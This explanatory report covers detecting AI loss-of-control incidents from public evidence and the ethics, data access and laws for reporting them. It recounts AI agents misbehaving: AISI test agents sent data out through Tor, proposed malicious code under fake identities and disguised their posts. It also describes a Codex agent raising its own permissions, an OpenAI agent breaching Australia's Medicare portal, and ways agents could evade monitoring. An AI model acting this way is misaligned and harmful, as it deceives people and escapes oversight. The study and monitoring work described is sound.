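The study by Bollinger and colleagues, published through Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, tried to work out in advance which traces were worth watching. It appeared on June 23, 2026, the day after the main activity on DseWiki stopped, though almost nobody outside OpenAI knew about that activity yet. The researchers combined existing literature with their 14 expert interviews and identified 12 observable traces. They rated each for feasibility (how practical it is to monitor) and detection value (how much it would help to reveal a loss of control). These five show how much the ratings vary:

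| Trace | Feasibility | Detection value |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts reported by users | High | High |
| Traffic to the providers that run AI models | Medium | High |
| Unexpected external connections, or copying across computer systems | Low, but high with regulatory access | High |
| Activity in public code repositories | High | Medium |
| Continuous activity at a pace no person could keep up | Medium | Low |

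The ratings are judgments rather than measurements. Bollinger and colleagues describe their frameworks as exploratory and say nobody has validated them against real incidents of loss of control, because no such incident had been confirmed.

User transcripts rate highly on both scales because the Observatory has already collected hundreds of them and they can show deception directly. But there may be no transcript to collect for agents with no user, such as those on DseWiki.

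Unexpected network connections could show that an agent had contacted a server it had no legitimate reason to contact, or had started a copy of itself elsewhere. Such evidence would be valuable because either event would be very serious. But an outsider who sees a new server in the public records usually can't tell who started it or whether they had permission. A regulator with the legal power to question the cloud company could use the same record much more easily.

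Round-the-clock activity is weak evidence of an AI agent because it is easy to mimic and ordinary scripts far outnumber agents. Suppose a site has 10,000 automated accounts, of which 100 belong to AI agents. If all the agents and half of the scripts post day and night, a search for continuous activity will find 100 agents and 4,950 scripts. Only about 2% of the flagged accounts will be agents, and most of those may be doing what their owners want. An agent could also avoid the search by posting more slowly. On DseWiki, speed was still a useful reason to look more closely, but the convincing evidence came from the messages themselves.

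The study also distinguishes two ways of losing control. An agent might escape and acquire resources on its own, or an institution might deploy an agent that gradually exceeds its intended role. Bollinger and colleagues prioritize the institutional case because it requires only existing capabilities. This kind of failure may leave no strange edits or servers. The relevant public traces are budgets, procurement records and regulatory filings, which they rate as highly feasible to monitor but of only medium value. For example, a hospital's budget might show that it had bought more AI tools, but not that its staff had stopped checking the results.

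### Is traffic to AI providers really open-source evidence?

Most AI agents run separately from the model they use. The agent's software sends a request over the internet to the company that runs the model, acts on the reply and then sends another request. A few cloud providers handle these requests for the most capable models. Bollinger and colleagues call this an "inference chokepoint" (inference means running a trained model) and consider it the most reliable structural point for detecting agents.

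An escaped agent could change its name and move to another server, but it would still need to send requests to its model. The model's provider can see those requests, and the network's operator can see that a computer is contacting the provider. A researcher with a web browser can't see the requests or the connection.

The study is inconsistent about who can monitor the chokepoint. It claims that outsiders can do so "without privileged access or regulatory powers". But it also describes this monitoring as close to signals intelligence, the interception of communications, and says that cloud providers and similar companies are the ones that can see the traces. The second description is more accurate. Provider traffic isn't public, so it isn't open-source intelligence. It could become open-source evidence if providers published it, perhaps as totals that protect customers' privacy.

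Even a provider could not tell from a request's arrival alone whether the agent that sent it was legitimate, because millions of legitimate agents send similar requests. It would have to look for unusual patterns, stolen account details or worrying content. This would be company monitoring, with its advantages and conflicts of interest.

This is one reason the study treats public evidence as a complement to other sources. It concludes that this evidence alone can't detect loss of control in real time or with high confidence, and the wiki case fits that conclusion well. Outsiders took about three months to recognize the agents and needed OpenAI's confirmation to be sure whose agents they were. But without the public logs, they might never have known what to ask OpenAI about.

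### An incident detected from inside

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found a comparable incident much faster. On the morning of July 28, 2026, its security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and stopped all test runs within an hour of the alert, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

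An agent working on a cybersecurity challenge proposed malicious code for a real open-source project on GitHub. It invented several identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting the code, but the maintainer refused. In the same exercise, one agent left messages on GitHub for others to find. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the developers' cybersecurity filters, so the incident is weak evidence of how often customers' agents do such things.

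AISI's staff could also calculate rates, because they had records of all 122 runs:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

These shares don't show how the models would compare in general, because some agents used accounts that earlier ones had left behind, so the runs weren't fully independent, and most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort. But outsiders couldn't have made even this rough comparison from GitHub, where they could see only some of the successful posts and none of the uneventful runs.

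An outsider would also have struggled to attribute the activity, because the agent used false identities and Tor, which left little indication on the public pages that a British government laboratory was involved. When someone challenged the proposed code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. AISI later worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left behind. This was a sensible way to protect other users, but researchers can no longer study most of the original evidence in public.

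Inside access doesn't guarantee quick detection. The AISI agents had been acting on the live internet since July 25, three days before the alert, which came from general security monitoring rather than a system designed to watch the test. An agent that hadn't used Tor might have continued for longer. Forlini reported that two critical incidents at OpenAI took months to come to light.

### Why do locally run agents leave the least evidence?

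Some agents run on their owner's computer but use a model in the cloud. When an OpenClaw agent uses Claude, for example, the owner's computer holds the files and the session log, but Anthropic receives every request to the model, so the company has a record that investigators could ask for.

A fully local agent uses a model that its owner has downloaded, so it sends no requests to a model provider and generates no cloud bill. Its commands and reasoning stay on one computer, where the owner can delete them, as can the agent if it has permission. If the agent spends a week reorganizing private files badly or dishonestly, there may be no evidence for anyone else to find.

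The agent becomes visible when it acts on someone else's system. A wiki would record its edits and a decoy server would record its visit, as they would for any other agent. But it would be much harder to tell which model was responsible, because the internet address might lead only to a home connection or a Tor relay. The model's developer couldn't confirm the incident either, because it would have no record of a session on a stranger's computer.

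If the agents on DseWiki had run this way, investigators would still have had the messages and their dates, but no Azure addresses, no visits from a company checking on its agents, and no company able to confirm that the agents were its own. The only clue to the agents' origin would have been their names, which anyone could have made up.

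## May researchers collect and publish what people post about their AI?

The agents on DseWiki had no privacy to lose, but a screenshot usually comes from a person and may show that person's work, health or family. Whether a researcher should use it depends largely on what the person thought they were agreeing to when they shared it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internet Research Ethics* says that online "visibility does not necessarily imply consent". Some people do want strangers to read their posts, such as a developer who warns, "Claude deleted my database, be careful". Others intend their posts for only a few readers, as when they send a share link to a colleague or post a screenshot in a small Discord group. A stranger who gets the link can open it, but the sender didn't invite them to. And some people don't know that anyone else can see their conversation.

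### Conversations exposed by accident

In the summer of 2025, search engines listed many thousands of chatbot conversations, often without the users' knowledge. ChatGPT users who shared a chat could tick a box that let search engines find it. *Thousands of private user conversations with Elon Musk's Grok AI chatbot* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Google indexed more than 4,500 of these chats, some highly personal. OpenAI removed the option around the end of July, saying it gave people too many chances to share things by accident.

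All of these users had formally consented by ticking the box, but Willison (2025) wrote in *The ChatGPT sharing dialog* that a substantial number had made private chats public unintentionally.

Grok's share button had no such box and no warning. It published each shared chat as a web page that search engines could read, and by August 22 they had indexed more than 370,000 chats. These included medical questions, business details and at least one password. Some users may only have wanted to email themselves a copy. Forbes contacted two people whose chats had appeared on Google, and neither knew the chats were there.

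Removing a page from search results doesn't delete every copy. The marketing company Growtika reported in *ChatGPT Chats Were Indexed, Then Removed From Search, But Still Remain Online* (2025) that the Internet Archive, a public library of saved web pages, still held more than 100,000 shared ChatGPT chats. The figure comes from a company blog and may be rough, but a determined researcher could probably still find many of these conversations.

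The Grok chats might also give a better idea than complaints on X of how often Grok misleads its users, because people post screenshots when something goes wrong but share chats for all sorts of reasons. Their usefulness doesn't make up for the missing consent, though. Researchers who want ordinary sessions can use donated conversations, such as those in WildChat, or ask the owners for permission.

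### Is the intention to warn others enough?

Shaffer Shane and colleagues justify collecting the posts mainly by the posters' intentions. They treat the posts as shared consensually, to alert peers to a problem. This is reasonable for most of the incidents they describe, but it can't be true of everything they collected. Their first screen rejected most of the posts as irrelevant, and many of those posters were presumably joking or advertising something. Screening out a joke automatically does little harm, as long as the researchers delete the post or store it securely.

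Even people who post deliberately to warn others may reveal more than they intended, because a share link can open a whole conversation, including private questions they asked earlier and forgot about.

People in distress are a harder case. Someone who believes a chatbot has uncovered a plot against them may post the transcript to raise an alarm. Such a post meets the researchers' condition, but the person may be horrified by it after recovering. Researchers shouldn't quote or link to such posts, and they should decide in advance what to do if a post suggests somebody is in danger.

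The scoring prompt already has the model consider whether a user seems paranoid, which could help researchers set these posts aside for more careful handling. But a file linking the label "paranoid" to an account would itself be sensitive health information, so the researchers should store the label separately from the account name.

Posters also can't consent for other people. A screenshot of an agent deleting email may show who sent the messages, and a conversation about a divorce may name the other spouse. Shaffer Shane and colleagues remove usernames, display names and user IDs before anyone reviews a post. They don't describe blurring names inside screenshots, and their scoring model transcribes each one, which makes any names easier to search for.

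They also use only language models whose providers don't retain inputs for training. This keeps the posts out of future models, but a provider may still store them for a while, for example to check for abuse. A contract that requires immediate deletion would protect people better.

### The permalink problem

The paper's main table undoes much of this protection. Next to its summaries of incidents, it prints the post numbers and permanent links for 26 different posts on X. Each link leads to the original post and the account behind it, and from there to the person's other public posts. Removing only the links wouldn't solve the problem, because anyone can put a post number into an X address and reach the same page.

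Most of the 26 posters probably wouldn't mind being included. But one summary mentions adult content in a user's configuration file, and another describes a user whom Grok misled for months. These people chose to tell their followers, but they may not have expected to appear in a research paper covered by the international press.

There is a good case for linking to posts, because readers can then open the post, look at the screenshot and judge whether the summary is fair. The unverified picture of Claude's summarizer is harder to check because it has no link. Links also let posters change their minds, since a link stops working if they delete the post, whereas a copy in a paper stays there.

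However, 26 links do very little to support the total of 698. They cover examples that the researchers picked, and outsiders still can't check the other 670 or so incidents. Three alternatives would expose people less:

| Remedy | How it helps the poster | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase the post and leave out the link | Strangers will find the account harder to identify | Readers have to trust the summary |
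| Keep the posts in a restricted archive | Only approved researchers can see the account | Someone has to run the archive and vet applicants |
| Ask the poster | They can refuse, or correct the summary | It takes time, and people who don't reply haven't consented |

Paraphrasing a post protects its author's identity only if the paraphrase leaves out exact quotations and unusual details. Searching for a phrase such as "so you'd stop being angry" could lead to the original post. A researcher can test a paraphrase by asking a colleague to use it to find the account.

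The best approach is to combine these remedies. Writing to 26 people would take an afternoon, and each message could ask for both context and permission. All 698 incidents could go into a restricted archive, where outside reviewers could do the audit needed to check the total. Posts by people in distress could appear only in the totals.

### What do research standards require?

No single ethical code covers this work. According to *Ethical Considerations for Open-Source Investigations into International Crimes*, open-source investigators draw on intelligence, journalism, law and social science, fields whose ethical principles overlap but differ. The Engine Room's *Responsible Open Source Investigations Workbook* (2022) starts from the principle "Just because you can, doesn't mean you should".

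University researchers often turn to the ethics guidelines of the Association of Internet Researchers (AoIR), which date from 2002 and reached version 3.0 in 2019 (AoIR, 2026). The guidelines are mostly questions for researchers to consider, such as what people in a particular forum expect, how vulnerable they are, and what could happen if a reader identified them. Researchers should return to these questions at each stage, since a post that is harmless in a dataset of millions may be harmful as a quotation. When a dataset is too large to ask everyone for consent, AoIR suggests asking the few people whose words will appear in print. For the CLTR study, that would mean contacting 26 people instead of everyone who wrote one of the 3.4 million posts.

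The OHCHR and UC Berkeley Human Rights Center's *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020) is a guide for investigators of war crimes and human rights violations. Under the protocol, investigators should make a plan, assess the risks to everyone involved, and record how they found each item. They should save the web address, the time and a copy of the page, then calculate a hash, a short code that would change if anyone altered the file.

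The Protocol also calls for data minimization, collecting only what is strictly necessary. PITG's *The Need for an OSINT Protocol for Journalists* (2026) argues that such rules suit someone building a legal case, while journalists have a different duty, to the public and the truth. Research on AI incidents falls somewhere in between. The CLTR study collected about 4,900 posts for every incident it found, but nobody can tell which posts matter before reading them. Researchers could reasonably delete the rejected posts after a few weeks and keep only a random sample to check whether the screening was accurate.

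Data protection law applies even when a post is public. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its British counterpart, researchers need a legal basis for using personal data. Consent is one of several, but they can often rely on a legitimate interest instead, if it outweighs the risk to the people concerned. Health information and other sensitive data have extra protection. One exception to this protection covers information that a person has "manifestly made public" about themselves, but not what they reveal about a spouse or a colleague.

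Both laws let researchers reuse data collected for another purpose, keep it longer, and in some cases refuse to delete it when asked. Researchers needn't notify each person if that would take disproportionate effort, but they should publish a notice explaining what they collect. In return, they must use safeguards, and they must do the work without identifying people if they can. Replacing names with codes is a useful safeguard, but the data is still personal if someone can trace it back to a person, as a post number allows.

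UK law also excludes research from these allowances if it is likely to cause someone substantial damage or distress, so a British organization such as CLTR has good reason to be careful with posts about mental health.

### Who controls access to the posts?

Researchers also need a lawful and affordable way to get the posts. In July 2026, X charged half a cent per post through its API, which lets programs request data directly. At that price, the posts in the CLTR study would cost about $17,000. Looking up a user's profile cost another cent, so a study that didn't need to know who its posters were could save money by skipping those lookups.

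By October, the standard plan was capped at 3 million posts a month, several times what the CLTR study collected in an average month. Projects that need more have to negotiate a price with X. X describes the standard plan as meant for hobbyists, prototypes and small applications (Duong, 2026, *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model*). Independent monitoring doesn't clearly fit any of these uses, so a long-running observatory should get written confirmation that X permits its work.

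The main obstacle to collecting Reddit posts is getting permission. Reddit limits how far back a search can go, restricts commercial use, and decides which researchers get wider access. Price is a smaller obstacle. In 2023 Reddit set a rate of $0.24 per 1,000 requests for heavy commercial use, and one request can return up to 100 posts, so 3.4 million posts could cost as little as about $8 at that rate.

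Scraping (using a program to copy web pages) avoids the fees but brings legal risks. X's terms prohibit it, and even a lawsuit that fails can be expensive for a small research group. In 2023, X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had used scraped posts to study hate speech. A US judge dismissed the case in 2024, finding that X was trying to punish the group for its speech, and X appealed.

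Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to let qualifying researchers use publicly accessible data, in real time where technically possible. Researchers at nonprofits can qualify if they are independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and keep the data secure. Under a separate procedure, researchers approved by a national regulator can request data that isn't public.

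On December 5, 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Act, partly for failing to give researchers this access. X's ban on scraping and its cumbersome application process both contributed to that failure (Pingen, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). X appealed in February 2026 (Brussels Signal, 2026). In July, the Commission accepted X's compliance plan and gave it six months to carry it out (Executive Digest, *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência*, 2026), so X has until about mid-January 2027. In September, the US government asked to join the court case on X's side (US Department of Justice, *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp*, 2026).

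Even if X complies fully, Article 40 may not cover a study like CLTR's. The research must concern systemic risks in the EU that arise from the platform's own service or from how people use it. A study of Grok's replies on X would have a good case for access, because Grok is built into the platform. The case would be weaker for a study of coding agents that delete files on people's laptops, because X is only where users report the problem.

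The law is starting to cover more services, however. Peers (2026) reports in *Digital Services Act* that in August 2026 the Commission added Reddit to its list of very large platforms and ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines. The extra duties normally begin four months later. Approved researchers might then be able to ask OpenAI for figures on how often ChatGPT misleads people. But OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT's other uses are exempt because the Commission listed it as a search engine.

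### When the platform's owner also makes an AI

xAI bought X in 2025, so the company that sells posts about misbehaving AI also makes one of the systems under observation. Bollinger and colleagues write that collecting transcripts doesn't depend on cooperation from frontier AI labs. On X, it does. The company can raise prices, change its search or close an account, and it can presumably see which search terms a customer uses.

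X also offers customers who spend at least $1,000 in a month 20% back as credit for using xAI's models. A project that paid $17,000 over five months could receive about $3,400. There is no evidence that X has used any of this to influence research on Grok, but an observatory should decline the credit, which it can do by not linking an xAI account. It should also publish its contract terms and compare Grok's share of incidents on X with Grok's share elsewhere.

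### Fairness to developers and posters

A developer should have a chance to respond before a researcher publishes a serious accusation. Sending the evidence a few days in advance might reveal a mistake. It would also prevent the developer from replying that it hadn't seen the findings, as OpenAI did about the German wiki. The researcher should publish the developer's reply but shouldn't let the developer veto the findings. If people are at risk, the researcher can shorten the wait.

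Notifying the developer can expose the poster, however. To check an incident, the developer may need the user's account name or a link to the session. It could then find the user's other conversations or close the account for breaking its rules. The researcher should therefore get the poster's permission before passing on anything that identifies them.

Corrections should be as easy to find as the original claim. A public list could mark each incident as unconfirmed, confirmed, disputed or withdrawn, and give the date and reason for every change. If the Replit incidents turn out to be duplicates, for example, the list should correct its total and include a note for anyone who has already quoted the old one. Withdrawn entries should stay on the list without the poster's name, so that the poster isn't permanently linked to an honest mistake.

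Posters can face harassment from people who think they are lying or attacking a favorite product. AoIR (2025) published a guide to help researchers handle harassment and doxxing, the malicious publication of private details. Posters face similar risks, usually without a university's help. A researcher can reduce these risks by leaving out the account name and warning the poster before publication.

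Employees may also lose their jobs. A programmer's screenshot can reveal an employer's confidential code, and the file paths in it often include the programmer's name. The employer may never notice a post with 40 views but is much more likely to notice a paper that links to it. Researchers should ask employees how publication could harm them and remove project names and file paths from any image they print. They should also tell employees that whistleblower protections in Britain and the EU cover a report to a regulator much more readily than a post on X.

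## How should findings reach regulators?

A regulator that receives evidence about an AI system can respond in several ways. Each response in this list needs better evidence than the one above it, because a mistake would do more damage:

| Response | Evidence needed | Cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Watch a pattern | Several plausible posts, even unverified ones | Some analysts' time |
| Question the developer | One preserved post whose author has answered questions | A few days' work for the company |
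| Demand records | A specific session or fault, after ruling out obvious fakes | Legal bills, and officials reading users' private chats |
| Open a case | Signs that a company broke a particular legal duty | Months of work and damage to the company's reputation |
| Restrict a service | Company records or the regulator's own tests, plus the company's defense | Other users lose the service |

Suppose that acting on a false report costs $C$, that acting on a true one prevents a net harm of $H$, and that the report has probability $p$ of being true. Acting is worthwhile if $pH > (1-p)C$, which means

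$$p > \frac{C}{C+H}$$

If a true report would let the regulator prevent £100,000 of harm, a phone call to the developer that might waste £1,000 of staff time is worthwhile even if the report has only a 1% chance of being true. Suspending a service over a false report would cost its other users £300,000, so suspension requires a probability of at least 75%. These amounts are invented, but they show why a regulator can reasonably ask a developer about an unverified screenshot, even though it will hardly ever have grounds to suspend a service because of one.

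### Grading a single post

Intelligence analysts often grade reports with the Admiralty code, a scheme from British naval intelligence that NATO countries still use. A letter rates the source and a number rates the information:

| Source | Information |
|---|---|
| A: completely reliable | 1: confirmed by other sources |
| B: usually reliable | 2: probably true |
| C: fairly reliable | 3: possibly true |
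| D: not usually reliable | 4: doubtful |
| E: unreliable | 5: improbable |
| F: impossible to judge | 6: impossible to judge |

For the post about Codex giving itself extra permissions when it was only supposed to read files, the source would be rated F if nobody knew anything about the poster. If the only evidence were a screenshot, the information might be rated 3, since the behavior is plausible and resembles other reports. A complete log could raise that rating to 2, and a matching record at OpenAI could raise it to 1. The source would still be rated F, because one accurate post doesn't establish a track record.

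Two separate grades also help when a famous researcher reposts an anonymous screenshot. Even if the researcher rates an A, the grade that matters is the original poster's. AI companies need grades too, and Bollinger and colleagues recommend assessing their safety disclosures as rigorously as any other interested party's account of itself.

An alert has to cover an event's severity and cause separately, because the code indicates neither. An F2 could be a misplaced file or a wiped database.

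### What should an alert contain?

Officials are more likely to act on one page than on a folder of screenshots. This invented alert describes an incident similar to the one involving Codex:

| Part of the alert | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | On November 3, a coding agent in read-only mode changed its own permissions and overwrote a file. The user restored the file from a backup. |
| Source | The user, a developer with no earlier reports about AI, who agreed to share the evidence with regulators but not to be named publicly |
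| Preserved copy | The post and the full session log, saved on November 4 with a hash of each file |
| Checks made | The log matches the screenshot and contains no instruction to change permissions. The behavior did not recur in 200 attempts. |
| Rival explanations | The user edited the log, a settings file allowed the change, or a software fault switched the mode. |
| Confidence | F2: the event probably happened, but the cause is unclear. |
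| Developer's reply | The company received the evidence on November 5 and is still investigating. |
| Request | Ask the company for its own record of the session and the number of similar cases. |

Officials can use the rival explanations to decide which records to ask for. For example, if a settings file might have allowed the change, they need that file. If the sender doesn't say what action they want, officials may not know whether it is a phone call or a ban.

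### How did researchers count Grok's images?

In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok to alter photos of women and children to show them in bikinis or sexual poses. Grok posted the results publicly from its own X account. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports more than 4.4 million Grok images in the nine days from December 31, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

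Three groups estimated how many of the images were sexualized. AI Forensics, a European nonprofit that investigates online platforms, published the first large count on January 5. For *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) collected 20,000 images without filtering them by content and classified them with Google's Gemini. A manual check of 100 images agreed with Gemini's figures on clothing.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) classified a random sample of 20,000 images with the help of AI. Conger and colleagues, writing for the New York Times, used one model to find images of women and another to judge whether they were sexual, then checked a selection by hand.

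| | AI Forensics | New York Times | CCDH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | December 25 – January 1 | January 1–7 | December 29 – January 8 |
| Images examined | 20,000 | 525,000 | 20,000 |
| What counted | People in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis | Sexualized images of women | People of any age or sex in sexual positions, revealing clothing or sexual fluids |
| Share of images | 53% | At least 41% | 65% |
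| Estimated total | None | 1.8 million | 3.0 million |

The shares differ partly because the groups counted different things over different periods. CCDH's definition is broad, since it includes swimwear.

The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the numbers behind CCDH's estimate. The sample contained 12,995 sexualized images, and Grok had made about 4.62 million images in total:

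$$\frac{12{,}995}{20{,}000} \times 4.62\text{ million} \approx 3.0\text{ million}$$

With such a large random sample, the sampling error is only about 30,000 images either way. The estimate for children is less precise because CCDH found only 101 such images, which scale up to 23,338. The 95% range is roughly 19,000 to 28,000, not counting mistakes in judging people's ages.

About 2% of the images in AI Forensics' sample showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger, but most of these were not sexualized. A manual review found 30 images of girls or young women in minimal attire, or 0.15% of the sample, compared with CCDH's 0.5%. Most of AI Forensics' sample dates from before the surge, which may explain part of the difference.

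### Why could outsiders sample Grok but not private chats?

CCDH could estimate a rate because Grok's account posted its images whether or not anyone complained, so an analytics company could count the total and researchers could draw a sample. The Loss of Control Observatory has no such total from which to estimate a rate.

The same method couldn't measure what people made in private. Conger and colleagues reported that Grok's separate app and website kept producing sexual images after X restricted the public account. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) analyzes 2,000 conversations with Grok, most of which contained nudity or sexual activity. AI Forensics reported images of suspected minors to French regulators. The conversations were good evidence that such images existed, but they weren't a random sample, so they couldn't show how common the images were among private users.

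AI Forensics also found that the share of public images showing people in minimal attire fell below 10% by January 13–14. That suggests X's restrictions had a large effect on the public account. But some users may have moved to the app, where outsiders couldn't count the images they made.

Researchers can access even public images only while the platform allows it. Marsh reports in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked research by the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch into sexualized images made without consent.

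### Did the counts influence regulators?

The order of events in January 2026 suggests that regulators reacted mainly to individual examples and public anger:

| Date | Official action | Outside count |
|---|---|---|
| January 2 | French authorities open an investigation after two lawmakers raise the issue | |
| January 5 | Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, contacts X and sets a deadline of January 9 | AI Forensics publishes its count |
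| January 8 | The European Commission orders X to keep documents about Grok until the end of 2026 | |
| January 12 | Ofcom opens a formal case, and Malaysia and Indonesia block Grok | |
| January 14 | California's attorney general opens an investigation | |
| January 22 | | CCDH and the New York Times publish estimates |
| January 26 | The Commission opens formal proceedings against X | |

The French investigation began before any of the counts appeared. Ofcom contacted X on the day AI Forensics published its count, as RTTNews' *UK's Ofcom Launches Probe Into X Over Online Safety Concerns* confirms, and the count may have had some influence. But Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) attributes the case to "widespread reports" and doesn't mention a count. CCDH's estimate appeared ten days after Ofcom opened its case. It may have added to the pressure on the Commission,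 which had already ordered X to preserve evidence.

Ofcom then gathered its own evidence. Ofcom says companies must answer its information requests accurately and on time or risk a fine. In February and March, its researchers tested X and Grok with accounts and devices Ofcom controlled, according to Digital Policy Alert. A regulator that has to defend a fine in court has good reason to prefer tests like these to an outside group's estimate.

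On February 3, Ofcom determined that xAI itself was outside its jurisdiction for this investigation, and no evidence could change that. Britain's Online Safety Act treats an AI image posted on X like any other post, but Katten's *Ofcom's Investigations into AI Platforms* explains that the Act doesn't cover some chatbots if users can interact only with the chatbot.

On October 14, Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content and complaints. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites Reuters' finding that Grok still produced sexualized images of people who users said had not consented. Ofcom could fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. In the most serious cases, it could also ask a court to order internet providers to block X. By early December, neither Ofcom nor the Commission had announced a decision about Grok.

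The counts may still affect those decisions, because both cases partly concern whether X assessed and reduced its risks. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that X's three annual risk reports never assessed Grok. One described the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Estimates of thousands of sexualized images of children in 11 days are strong evidence against that assessment.

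CCDH also rechecked the 101 images of children in its sample and found that 29 were still publicly accessible in posts on January 15, Holyrood reports in *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research*. This is directly relevant to X's duty to remove illegal content quickly.

The Grok case suggests that regulators should get clear examples first and a careful estimate later. The examples can justify urgent questions, and the estimate can help regulators test a company's claims about scale and check whether its remedy works.

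### Who has to report an AI incident?

Ofcom could act on Grok because the images were on a social network that it already regulated. For most AI incidents, an outsider has to find a different legal route. These are the main ones as of December 2026:

| Law | Who must report, and how fast | Can an outsider start the process? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, "without undue delay"; the code of practice sets limits of 2 to 15 days | Not formally, but anyone can send evidence to the developer or the EU's AI Office |
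| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems, normally within 15 days; 10 days for a death and 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Anyone may complain to a national authority about a breach of the Act |
| EU AI Act, Article 90 | Nobody has to report, but a panel of independent scientists may send the AI Office a formal alert | Only by persuading the panel |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Yes, members of the public can submit reports |
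| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, within 72 hours, from January 1, 2027 | Anyone can write to the state, but that doesn't start the 72 hours |
| UK | No general duty for AI developers | Only through existing regulators, such as Ofcom |

Article 55 has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. Under the code of practice, companies should look for incidents in sources such as social media posts and incident databases, so the Observatory's findings could help prompt a company to file its own report.

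Article 73 will have little practical effect for now. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for those built into regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

The Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure, so a deleted inbox probably wouldn't qualify.

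Article 90 of the EU AI Act could be a better route for reporting patterns of incidents. The scientific panel can alert the AI Office if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The AI Office may then demand documents or evaluate the model, though it doesn't have to act. A series of well-documented incidents could persuade the panel to send an alert, but outsiders who submit evidence have no right to a reply.

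California gives outsiders the clearest route. Its Office of Emergency Services must accept reports from the public as well as from developers. It must review the developers' reports; it can review the public's but is not required to. Both kinds of report are exempt from public records requests, so a researcher may never learn what happened to theirs.

California's definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. It covers loss of control that causes death or injury, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, but nearly all the deception in the CLTR study was aimed at users. The law applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, so a capable model trained more efficiently can fall outside it.

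In Britain, Ofcom does not rule on individual complaints, but it can use them as evidence. Eligible organizations can also file a "super-complaint" about a wider problem, which Ofcom must answer. Neither route helps much with a coding agent that deletes a user's files. The AI Security Institute has the technical expertise to investigate such a case, but Bollinger and colleagues point out that institutes like it lack the legal power to punish companies or make them pause a deployment.

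### What would a duty have changed for Australia?

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The government didn't learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

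If OpenAI had noticed the breach immediately and had a duty to tell Australia within 72 hours, officials would have known at least two months earlier. They could have closed the weakness and checked whether other agents had used it. But if OpenAI noticed only in September, a 72-hour deadline starting at discovery would have changed almost nothing. Such a deadline might also give a company a reason not to look for breaches, since it can't miss a deadline for something it hasn't discovered. A reporting duty therefore works much better alongside a duty to monitor.

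The definition of an incident matters as much as the deadline. Minor effects would probably not meet California's requirement of death or injury. The New York law largely follows California's definition and hasn't taken effect yet. A law limited to serious harm would not have covered this breach, even though the breach showed that an agent could enter a government health system.

A report filed with California's emergency office also wouldn't automatically reach the Australian government. Australian data protection law mostly places duties on the organization that holds the data, but the agency running the portal couldn't report a breach it didn't know about. An effective law would require the developer to tell the owner of the affected system as well as a regulator.

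### Three proposals

CLTR wants governments to require companies to report severe incidents and near misses, and to have emergency powers to respond. A near miss is an event that could easily have caused serious harm but didn't. For example, the UK AI Security Institute's test agent proposed malicious code to a real software project, and only the maintainer's refusal kept it out. The Medicare breach might also count as a near miss.

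Emergency powers could let officials demand logs within hours or order a company to suspend an agent. Access to the logs would fill the biggest gap in public evidence, the lack of company records. But someone has to decide what counts as an emergency. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control incident should trigger an emergency response.

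Bollinger and colleagues propose an international body that would monitor AI systems but not regulate them or respond to emergencies. It would be federated, so governments, universities, nonprofits and individual investigators could contribute evidence under shared standards. One model for the body is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which uses public information alongside its inspections. They estimate it would need about $50 million over its first two to three years.

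This body could start work without waiting for new laws, and it could look at every country's companies. It couldn't force any of them to hand over records, however, so its contributors might have found the messages on DseWiki but couldn't have made OpenAI explain them. Bollinger and colleagues also call for mandatory incident reporting, which makes their plan a companion to CLTR's more than a rival. (CLTR's Tommy Shaffer Shane was the expert adviser to their study, so its support for CLTR's approach isn't fully independent.)

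The Institute for Security and Technology proposes a common scale for describing the danger, modeled on schemes such as Britain's terrorism threat levels:

| Level | Typical evidence |
|---|---|
| 0: baseline | No signs of loss of control, even in research |
| 1: low | Signs only in research or controlled tests |
| 2: medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that agree |
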